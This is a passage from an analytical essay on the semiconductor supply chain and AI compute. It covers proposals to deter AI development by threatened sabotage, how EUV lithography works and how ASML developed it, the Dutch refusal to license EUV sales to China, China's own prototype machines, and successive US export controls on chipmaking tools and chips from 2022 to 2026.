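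China would be unlikely to gain a working chip industry by conquering Taiwan. TSMC's fabs need experienced engineers, many of whom might leave or refuse to cooperate. They also need continuing help from foreign suppliers, which would probably stop serving them. Chinese companies also buy chips from Taiwan, so the shortage would affect them too. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would keep its lead for some time.

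Such a war would slow AI only as a side effect, and most governments would spend heavily to restore production as fast as they could. TSMC's expansion in Arizona should make the loss less severe in the 2030s than it would be now.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of force to restrain AI directly. They argued that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI projects, covertly at first and openly as a last resort, rather than let the rival gain a decisive lead. Each side would expect this and hold back. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and thought it already described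 relations between the leading powers. The threat applies to AI projects, not fabs; for chips, they recommended export controls and more manufacturing in the United States.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at RAND, criticised the nuclear comparison soon afterwards. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which nobody could miss. Under the new proposal, a state would have to strike before a rival built a dangerous system. It would have to judge how close the rival was, and much of that progress happens in software that outsiders cannot see. The rival might consider the attack unprovoked and retaliate. The unilateralist's curse makes the problem worse, because if several states are watching the same project, the one with the most alarming estimate will act first.

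Defenders of the idea can answer that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone proposes it, so clear warnings are better than surprises. That is a fair argument for communication between governments but a weaker one for relying on threats. Deterrence also would not limit the number of chips, since each side would still want as many as possible in case the arrangement failed.

Branwen predicted "with ~100% confidence" that no military would ever make a conventional attack on fabs to delay AGI. He based this on the late 1940s, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons and expected the Soviet Union to build them within five to ten years. Some Americans proposed a preventive attack or an ultimatum, but the government chose an arms race, even though the nuclear danger was better established than the danger from AI was in 2012.

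No such attack has taken place, and a war over Taiwan would not refute the prediction, because its purpose would be different. But the reasoning is less secure than the figure suggests, because states have bombed facilities to delay a technology. Israel struck an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons or a protector that did. Leading-edge fabs, however, are in the United States and in allies or partners that it might defend, and China, which has advanced fabs of its own, has nuclear weapons. An attacker would risk a major war and would lose its own supply of chips. These are good reasons to think Branwen was right about fabs, but they depend on present alliances and on how dangerous governments believe AI to be, and both could change.

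## The refusal to sell EUV machines to China

No chipmaker in China has received an EUV machine. ASML needs a Dutch export licence to ship one there, and it has not had a valid licence since 2019. Chips much finer than 7 nanometres are very hard to make economically without EUV, so the lack of these machines holds back not only the company that placed the first order but also China's other processor makers, its memory makers and the companies that design chips for them to produce.

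### How the machine makes its light

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. Engineers describe a pattern of parallel lines by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest half-pitch that a single exposure can print is

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres, and their film of water raises NA to 1.35, so the limit is about 36 nanometres. Most EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres. In practice both kinds stay somewhat above these limits.

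Strong light at 13.5 nanometres is very hard to produce. ASML's machines make it from tin:

1. A generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, which gives the next pulse a larger target.
3. A much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The plasma gives off light of many wavelengths, including 13.5 nanometres.
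4. A curved mirror collects this light and focuses it into the rest of the machine.
5. More mirrors direct it on to the photomask, which in an EUV machine is itself a mirror.
6. A last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern and projects it on to the wafer.

The machine repeats the first three steps 50,000 times a second. ASML puts the temperature at about 500,000 degrees, while World of Photonics, a trade fair's website, gives 220,000.

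EUV light has to travel through a vacuum because air absorbs it, as TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* explains. Glass lenses would absorb it too, so the machine uses mirrors coated with many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections. A weak source would therefore take a long time to expose each wafer, and the fab would produce too few chips to pay for the machine.

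### Why it took decades

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. In 1997, Intel and other American chipmakers formed a company to develop the technology with three US national laboratories, and the project took six years instead of the planned three, according to *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008). ASML built a working prototype in 2001. ASML told Reuters that it then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019 (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

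The light source caused much of the delay. Its output stayed at a few watts for years, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile from the international optics society SPIE. Cymer, a San Diego company, showed an unstable 30-watt source in 2007 but didn't reach the 250 watts needed for volume production until 2014, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*. ASML had bought Cymer the year before to speed up the work. By then, ASML and the German company Carl Zeiss had also spent 20 years on the optics.

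Zeiss still makes the mirrors, each of which takes months to make, and TRUMPF, another German company, makes the laser. More than 800 suppliers provide the other parts. A competitor would have to match Zeiss and TRUMPF as well as ASML, which helps explain why Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market.

### Price, output and waiting time

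ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is about €240 million ($270 million) per machine. The machine that China ordered in 2018 cost $150 million.

ASML makes few EUV machines, although all leading-edge production depends on them. It recorded sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It plans to make about 65 of the standard model in 2026 and, if it expands as planned, could make roughly 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates that a fab processing 15,000 wafers a month needs ten machines, so the planned output for 2026 would equip six or seven such fabs.

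Even approved customers have to wait for EUV machines. At the end of 2025 ASML had unfilled EUV orders worth €25.5 billion, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. That is about a hundred machines at the latest average price, or a year and a half of production at the 2026 rate. By October 2026 customers were placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030. ASML currently loses few EUV sales by refusing China, because it can sell every machine it makes to other customers.

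### The Cold War embargo

The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. It had no founding treaty, but its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of banned goods, including computers and chipmaking equipment. Member governments could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s they did thousands of times a year, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom implies for controls on China.

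The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of Western technology. The KGB, its main intelligence service, set up a directorate for this in 1963, and about a thousand KGB officers were working on it by the early 1980s. About 60 agents worked from the consulate near Silicon Valley. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes "shopping lists" of wanted technology and credits the KGB and military intelligence with about 70 percent of the most important military items acquired from the West. Firms based in the United States and West Germany also helped with the most advanced Soviet chip plant. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled milling equipment that made Soviet submarines quieter.

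Estimates of the effect on chips vary. The head of the Pentagon's export control programme thought in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. Asia Times cites estimates of at least seven years for electronics in the mid-1980s. The Pentagon had a reason to stress the losses because it wanted stricter controls, but even by its figures the Soviet Union was still several years behind after a decade of successful espionage.

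Historians have mostly attributed the Soviet lag in chips to the Soviet economy itself. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that copying kept Soviet engineers behind, because the technology had moved on by the time they had reproduced a plant. He told Freethink, in *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, that they also lacked the large civilian market that paid for American research. Factory managers had quotas, which a new process could make them miss. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another.

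Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the CoCom embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry think that for practical purposes it worked, while *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet system did more damage than CoCom. These judgments are compatible, because a country that is slow to master foreign technology suffers more from each delay in getting it. CoCom is therefore a poor guide to how long an embargo would hold back a country that learns quickly, as China has done with solar panels and batteries.

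CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and names no target country. Members share a list of sensitive goods and exchange information, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. EUV machines were on the list, so ASML needed a licence, which only the Dutch government could grant or refuse.

### The sale that did not go ahead

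SMIC placed the order in April 2018, according to a Nikkei report cited in Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. ASML has never named the customer. The Dutch government granted a licence that year, and American officials began trying to stop the shipment.

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale under US law, which let them require a licence for many foreign products if American parts made up more than 25 percent of the product's value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell short of that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. American laboratories had helped develop the technology and ASML made the light source in San Diego, but that did not give the United States control over the finished machine.

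The United States could now only try to persuade the Dutch government, and officials from the two countries held at least four rounds of talks. During a visit in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June, and on 18 July White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the machine. The Dutch government did not grant a new licence in the following eight weeks, the normal period for a renewal. It did not announce a ban and declined to discuss the case.

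In January 2020 the American ambassador confirmed that the United States had pressed the Dutch government to refuse ASML an export licence for China, and described EUV as "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places", according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). ASML had reapplied for the licence and was still waiting. The United States has since extended its own rules on chipmaking tools, but the 2019 decision was made by the government of the Netherlands, a country of 17 million people, which let ASML's licence lapse. No Chinese fab had installed an EUV machine by then, so China's engineers had none to maintain and no experience of using them in production.

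### Printing finer lines without EUV

A chipmaker with immersion DUV machines can get below the 36-nanometre limit by splitting one layer's pattern across several masks. It prints and etches widely spaced lines, coats the wafer again, and prints a second set in the gaps. In theory, two exposures can halve the half-pitch to 18 nanometres and four can reduce it to 9. In a related method, the chipmaker prints lines once, deposits material along their sides and removes the originals, which leaves twice as many lines. TSMC used such methods, without EUV, to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

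Each extra exposure takes time. ASML's current EUV machine can expose 230 wafers an hour, and its next immersion model will expose 330. But if a layer needs four exposures, the immersion machine can finish that layer on only about 80 wafers an hour. The fab also needs more masks, and more machines to coat, etch, clean and inspect the wafers between exposures.

Yield also suffers, because every extra step can misalign the patterns or introduce a defect. If each exposure, with the steps around it, ruined 1 percent of the chips, ten layers with one exposure each would leave 90 percent working, while ten layers with four exposures each would leave 67 percent. Real error rates differ between fabs and layers, but the losses always multiply in this way.

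The refusal to sell EUV machines to China has made advanced Chinese chips expensive and scarce, but it has not prevented China from making them. According to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, China claims to have come close to 3-nanometre capabilities by using several exposures to match one EUV exposure, though most of its leading-edge production is still at around 7 nanometres. An industry official quoted in the article said that the economics of this method "simply don't work". That is true for a company competing with TSMC on price, but a chipmaker with state support and customers who cannot buy from TSMC can tolerate much higher costs.

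### China's own machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. Reuters based its account on unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese government did not comment.

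Former ASML engineers built the prototype, some under false names. In 2019, China had begun an intensive campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across research institutes and companies. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss.

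In a separate project, Langdao Silex, a company founded by Tsinghua University alumni, exhibited an EUV light source in October 2026 that it said produced more than 15 watts. It did not switch the source on at the fair, and nobody outside the company has verified the figure. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to have measured the power at the plasma, whereas ASML's figures account for losses at the collecting mirror. Langdao expects to need another three to five years before it can sell such a source.

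| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype machine | 2001 | Early 2025, produces light only |
| Light source | 250 watts in volume production since 2018 | 15 watts claimed in 2026, unverified |
| First chips | Commercial chips in 2019 | Working chips on the prototype: official goal 2028, 2030 more realistic |
| Volume production of machines | About 65 in 2026 | None |

The dates that Reuters' sources gave for China's first chips refer to working chips from a prototype. A production machine has to expose hundreds of wafers an hour, keep dust off its masks and run for months with little interruption. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that China could demonstrate a single machine but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, has no doubt that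 it is technically feasible and considers only the timing uncertain. China already knows that the method works, which ASML did not know in 2001.

China is closer to replacing immersion DUV machines than EUV machines. In 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. It was meant for 28-nanometre chips but could reach finer nodes through repeated exposure. Huawei is building a research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, and the government has directed part of its latest chip investment fund to lithography. Chinese fabs still buy from ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China.

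### Did the refusal speed up substitution?

Opponents of export controls argue that a country cut off from foreign machines will build its own sooner. *Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests that scarcity may be improving China's technology in the long run, and quotes a Taiwanese chip executive who thinks controls force China to become more creative. ASML's finance chief has made a similar argument against wider bans, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, though such bans would reduce ASML's sales.

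The claim makes economic sense. A fab that can buy ASML's machines has no reason to risk its yield on an untested Chinese one, and without customers, Chinese toolmakers cannot learn from their mistakes. An embargo gives them those customers. Bernstein Research expects Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for wafer-processing equipment to rise from 28 percent in 2026 to 52 percent in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese news report. The recruitment campaign also began in the year the Dutch licence expired, which is consistent with the claim.

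China had, however, made self-sufficiency in chips a national priority well before 2019 and was already spending tens of billions of dollars on it. It would probably have tried to build EUV machines even if ASML had been allowed to sell them there, and it would then have had complete machines to study and engineers trained to run them. The Shenzhen team has instead had to work from salvaged parts. People close to the Chinese effort told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed progress towards self-sufficiency for years. Their account deserves more weight than predictions by companies that want to keep selling to China.

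The two positions conflict less when they are applied to particular machines. Chinese companies already make many of the tools that etch wafers and deposit films, so an embargo on those tools gives them a market they can soon supply. No one in China could supply an EUV machine in 2019, and that is still true in 2026. Refusing to sell EUV machines gives Chinese companies more reason to develop their own, which shortens a very long task, but Chinese chipmakers have to wait in the meantime.

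A rough calculation supports the claim that the refusal delayed China by about a decade. If SMIC had received its machine in 2019 and kept getting more, it might have made EUV chips in volume by about 2022. ASML took 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. If China needs only half as long, it will make commercial chips in 2034, twelve years later than it otherwise might have. If it succeeds by 2030, the delay will be eight years, but China would still be behind, because TSMC plans to use ASML's next generation of machines by about then. Those machines have an NA of 0.55 and a limit of about 6 nanometres.

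The refusal delays China's AI development less than its EUV production, because Chinese companies can use more chips of an older type. The Dutch government will lose its power to hold back new Chinese fabs once China produces its own EUV machines in volume.

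## The US controls on chipmaking tools since October 2022

Before October 2022, the United States mostly restricted sales to particular Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell to listed organisations. The Bureau listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, but unlisted Chinese chipmakers could still buy nearly every kind of American tool. In October 2022, the Bureau began to restrict supplies to every fab in China that makes chips above a certain technical level, whoever owns it.

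### The rule of October 2022

US export rules apply to three groups of goods: those in or from the United States, foreign goods with more than a certain share of American content (usually 25 percent for China), and some foreign goods produced with American technology. The rules cover direct exports, resale between foreign countries, and transfers inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added thresholds that define an advanced fab.

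| Kind of chip | A fab in China counts as advanced if it makes |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | Chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors |
| NAND (flash memory) | Chips with 128 layers or more |
| DRAM (working memory) | Chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |

Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat, and chipmakers need them at the finer nodes. Node names no longer match a physical dimension, so checking for these transistors stops a company from escaping the rule by renaming its process. SMIC was already making 14-nanometre chips, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, had passed 128 layers. The thresholds therefore put existing production at risk as well as future progress.

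The rule created a list of advanced chipmaking tools that need a licence for any fab in China, and defined them by what they can do. One entry covered machines that fill tiny gaps in a chip with cobalt or tungsten and leave no hole wider than 3 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) answered comments from companies that showed how hard such definitions are to get right. One commenter said that the entry also caught tools for older chips, and that foreign companies sold such tools too. Another pointed out that the list had missed a chemical method of depositing cobalt, and the Bureau added it.

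A separate end-use rule covers everything else a fab buys. A seller needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a spare part or an ordinary pump, if it knows the item will help to make chips at an advanced fab in China. If the seller cannot find out what the fab makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. The rule also covers items for developing or producing chipmaking tools in China, so it restricts supplies to Chinese toolmakers. The Bureau reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them, but it judges those for fabs owned by American or allied companies case by case.

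The rule also restricts "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They need a licence to ship a foreign product to an advanced Chinese fab, arrange its shipment or service it, even if the product has no connection with the United States. Congress had given the Bureau of Industry and Security power over Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau argued that China mixed its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that an American could not tell where advanced chips would end up. It cited nuclear weapons, missiles, military AI and surveillance as dangers, but did not propose to slow AI worldwide.

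Finally, the Bureau extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the US claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with US technology. For example, if a Chinese company designs a powerful enough AI processor and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs an American licence to send it to China. The chip never passes through the United States, but TSMC uses American tools and software to make it. The 2022 versions of the rule covered advanced chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and a wide range of goods for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, but not foreign-made chipmaking tools in general.

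The tool list and the end-use rule took effect on 7 October, the day the Bureau released them, and the limits on US persons followed five days later. Goods already on their way could still arrive under the old rules if they left before 7 November. The Bureau expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, with 1,600 for chips and computers and only about 80 from the three sets of provisions on chipmaking. That estimate is a poor measure of how much trade the tool rules would stop, because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

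### One order for an etching machine

Suppose that a toolmaker in California receives an order for an etching machine from a Chinese-owned fab. The fab makes 28-nanometre processors with flat transistors. Under the current rules, the seller has to work through these questions:

1. *Do US rules apply to the machine?* Yes, because it comes from California.
2. *Is it on the list of advanced tools?* If so, the seller needs a licence whatever the fab makes. Assume that it is not.
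3. *What does the fab make?* Its 28-nanometre chips are below the threshold. If the same facility also made 14-nanometre chips, the seller would need a licence and would probably not get one. The seller would also need one if the customer refused to say what it made.
4. *Is anyone involved in the sale on the Entity List?* If the fab belongs to a listed company, the seller needs a licence even for a machine that makes old types of chip.
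5. *Has the Bureau written to the seller about this customer?* The Bureau can require a licence by letter when it sees too great a risk that goods will reach a forbidden use.

If none of these conditions applies and the seller has no reason to suspect a military use, it can ship the machine without a licence. Whether the seller needs a licence therefore depends heavily on facts that only the customer knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends that sellers get a signed statement of how the customer will use the goods, but tells them to check other information too.

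If the company had built the same machine in Malaysia in 2022, the machine would have fallen outside US jurisdiction as long as American parts made up less than a quarter of its value. American employees would still have needed a licence to send it to an advanced fab or service it there. Since December 2024, US rules have covered many listed tools from Malaysia, even those with hardly any American parts. But if a Dutch or Japanese company builds its own version at home, its own government usually decides whether to allow the export.

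### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

Under the American rule, Chinese fabs could still buy some similar tools from other countries. Many companies complained that the United States had acted alone, and some wanted it to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that replaced CoCom. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the danger was too urgent to wait. The group probably would not have agreed to the controls anyway, since it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

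The US government instead negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands, where most of the important toolmakers outside the United States are based. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and requires licences for 23 types of equipment used in cleaning, depositing, etching, lithography and inspection. The rule does not name China, but it excludes China from the 42 friendly countries and regions for which sellers can use a simpler procedure.

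The Dutch rule followed on 1 September. ASML now needed a licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines (the NXT:2000i and later models) as well as its EUV machines. The rule also covered some Dutch machines that deposit very thin films. ASML had licences to deliver some immersion machines to China until the end of 2023.

Neither country copied the American system in full. Their rules apply mainly to listed equipment and related software and technology. One company pointed out in its comments to the Bureau that, unlike the United States, neither country forbade its citizens to help advanced Chinese fabs.

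### What the United States added in October 2023

A year after the first rule, the Bureau moved its tool list into the categories it already used for other chipmaking equipment and added more types of machine. It also extended the licence requirement for these tools beyond China to Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, which makes it harder for a buyer to route tools through those places.

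The Bureau also changed how it treats foreign machines with American parts. The 25 percent threshold had kept US officials from blocking the EUV sale in 2019. The 2023 rule lowered the permitted American share to zero for certain older immersion machines if they were going to an advanced fab and the exporting country did not control them. The rule covered two ASML models until September 2024, when the Netherlands began to license them itself, so ASML applied to the Dutch government instead.

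The Bureau relaxed the rules in other respects. It gave toolmakers a temporary licence to keep buying parts from China while they looked for other suppliers. It also made it easier for Americans to work for companies based in closely allied countries. These companies had feared losing staff. Samsung and SK Hynix had received a one-year exemption for their Chinese fabs in 2022. In October 2023 the Bureau made them "validated end users", which let them import approved American tools to those fabs indefinitely without individual licences.

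### Wider reach in December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) then extended the controls to more tools, more companies and HBM, the stacked memory that AI processors need. It also created two Foreign Direct Product Rules for chipmaking equipment. The first covers listed tools made outside the United States if they are products of American technology or contain a chip made with that technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so the rule can cover a tool with very little American content. The rule exempts tools from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The second covers a broader range of foreign equipment for 16 Chinese organisations.

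In the same package, the Bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including many toolmakers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Bureau also placed controls on "node-agnostic" tools, which can make both old and advanced chips, and on more of the equipment that fabs use for repeated exposure. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) describes new categories for machines that support advanced production but do not need the strictest control. Licensing for these machines depends more on the fab and the buyer than on the machine.

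The new limits on HBM affected mainly Samsung and SK Hynix. China's own memory makers could try to produce HBM themselves, so the Bureau also revised its definition of advanced DRAM. The 18-nanometre threshold had proved weak, as Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the Chinese company leading the effort to make HBM, reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below it. The new definition takes account of how densely a chip stores data and whether it is built for stacking, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

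The United States changed the controls in a few large steps, and many of the changes corrected earlier omissions. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that AMEC, one of China's leading toolmakers, was a validated end user until December 2024. That status let AMEC import approved American goods without individual licences for more than two years after the United States began to restrict Chinese toolmaking.

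### Yearly approvals and private letters

The Bureau does not seem to have made a general update to the tool rules since December 2024. The main changes since then have applied to particular companies. In September 2025 the Bureau withdrew the exemptions for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs, effective at the end of the year. Both companies had invested in these fabs for many years, and the fabs would have been hard to maintain without access to American tools and parts.

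The government replaced the exemptions with annual approvals. The Korean companies can keep their fabs running, but have less certainty when they plan new investment. *Chips War update*, a personal newsletter by kdwalmsley, relays an August 2026 Reuters report that both companies were evaluating tools from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, in case the United States tightened its controls. Both companies said they had not tested AMEC's machines in their Chinese fabs. If they bought them, a rule intended to limit Chinese chipmaking would have given AMEC two of the world's most demanding customers.

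In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to toolmakers about Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. Such letters are faster than a new rule and can apply to a single customer. The law lets the Bureau give the first notice orally if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days. But a letter to one toolmaker does not bind its competitors, and outsiders may learn of it only from the press.

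The government can also withdraw a letter quickly. In May 2025 the Bureau told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The Congressional Research Service says the Bureau also reportedly held back other controls during the tariff talks. China's power over raw materials has therefore given it some influence over rules the United States made on its own.

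### The rules on finished chips

In October 2022 the Bureau restricted advanced chips as well as chipmaking tools, because tool controls would do little to limit China's AI compute if Chinese companies could buy the best chips from Nvidia. Chip controls alone would also lose much of their effect in time if Chinese fabs had every tool they needed to make equivalents.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best processors with slower connections between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the companion to that year's tool rule, tightened the thresholds to cover these chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less computing power but fast memory. The US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025, then approved sales in August on condition that it received 15 percent of the proceeds. In January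 2026 it agreed to consider sales of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. More powerful chips still faced a presumption of denial.

A Chinese designer can also order AI chips from a foreign foundry under a false description. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging companies. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless the designer is on an approved list or other evidence shows otherwise. A November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

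The November rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Bureau calculates this by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands that developers use to train a leading model.

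The licence requirement can also apply to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, its owner may need permission for the change, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

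These changes leave American policy somewhat inconsistent. The government has allowed some sales of fairly advanced chips to China while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent the same chips elsewhere. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. But each chip sold also replaces one that the tool controls stop a Chinese fab from making.

### What critics say the tool rules miss

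Critics argue that the tool rules focus too much on individual plants and companies. The end-use rule depends on what a particular facility makes, so a chipmaker can equip an older plant freely while it runs an advanced one nearby. It could then convert the older plant or move machines between the two. One company warned the Bureau in its comments that Chinese foundries sometimes resold tools, or entire production lines, to makers of military goods.

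The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that such transfers already required a licence and that toolmakers usually had staff on site who could notice them. Their presence is a reasonable safeguard while the supplier's engineers visit regularly, but a weaker one at a plant that relies on its own technicians. The Congressional Research Service also reports that American officials have had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

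The Entity List has a similar weakness because it names particular organisations and subsidiaries. In 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a group backed by the Chinese government and reportedly transferred some research staff and chip-design skills to it. The Bureau did not list Honor, which resumed business with American suppliers. CXMT was still unlisted in September 2025. That month the Bureau extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended this extension in November as part of a trade truce. The extension would not have covered companies with no formal ownership link to a listed one.

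The controls also leave gaps in components and servicing. China's toolmakers still need imported valves, pumps, lasers and vacuum parts for machines they cannot yet build entirely from Chinese components. American suppliers need a licence to provide these for controlled tools, but allied governments have not adopted an equivalent rule for all such parts. Tools already in China need regular adjustment and replacement parts, so ending service would reduce a fab's output long before its machines wore out. When American companies stop this work, Dutch, Japanese and other foreign engineers can often continue to service their own companies' machines. Pending legislation in Congress aims to close these gaps.

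Chinese chipmakers have also bought many tools before each deadline. The Congressional Research Service says that slow rule-making can give companies advance notice, and that temporary licences let some sales continue after a rule takes effect. Figures from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, cover Chinese chipmakers' purchases after the first rule.

| Year | Sales of new chipmaking equipment in China | Share of world sales |
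|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 42% |

Sales rose by 75 percent in two years. China's share of ASML's machine sales went from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024, although ASML expects a much lower share in 2026. These figures do not show that the rules failed, because most of the machines were legal purchases for older chips, and the totals include tools for foreign-owned fabs in China. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders that it could fill when other customers postponed theirs. But many of the tools can help make advanced chips if a company moves them or combines them with others. A country that has stockpiled tools can also keep its fabs supplied for some time after a stricter rule begins.

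Governments could reduce stockpiling by announcing a rule and enforcing it on the same day, as the United States did in October 2022. That is difficult when several governments must agree first. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023 and put them into force four to six months later.

The Bureau accused some of the Chinese organisations it listed in September 2025 of obtaining controlled tools for SMIC. The Justice Department has investigated Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, over possible sales to SMIC through a subsidiary in South Korea. Offences can be hard to prove because a seller's liability often depends on what it knew about the buyer.

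### The toolmakers' objections

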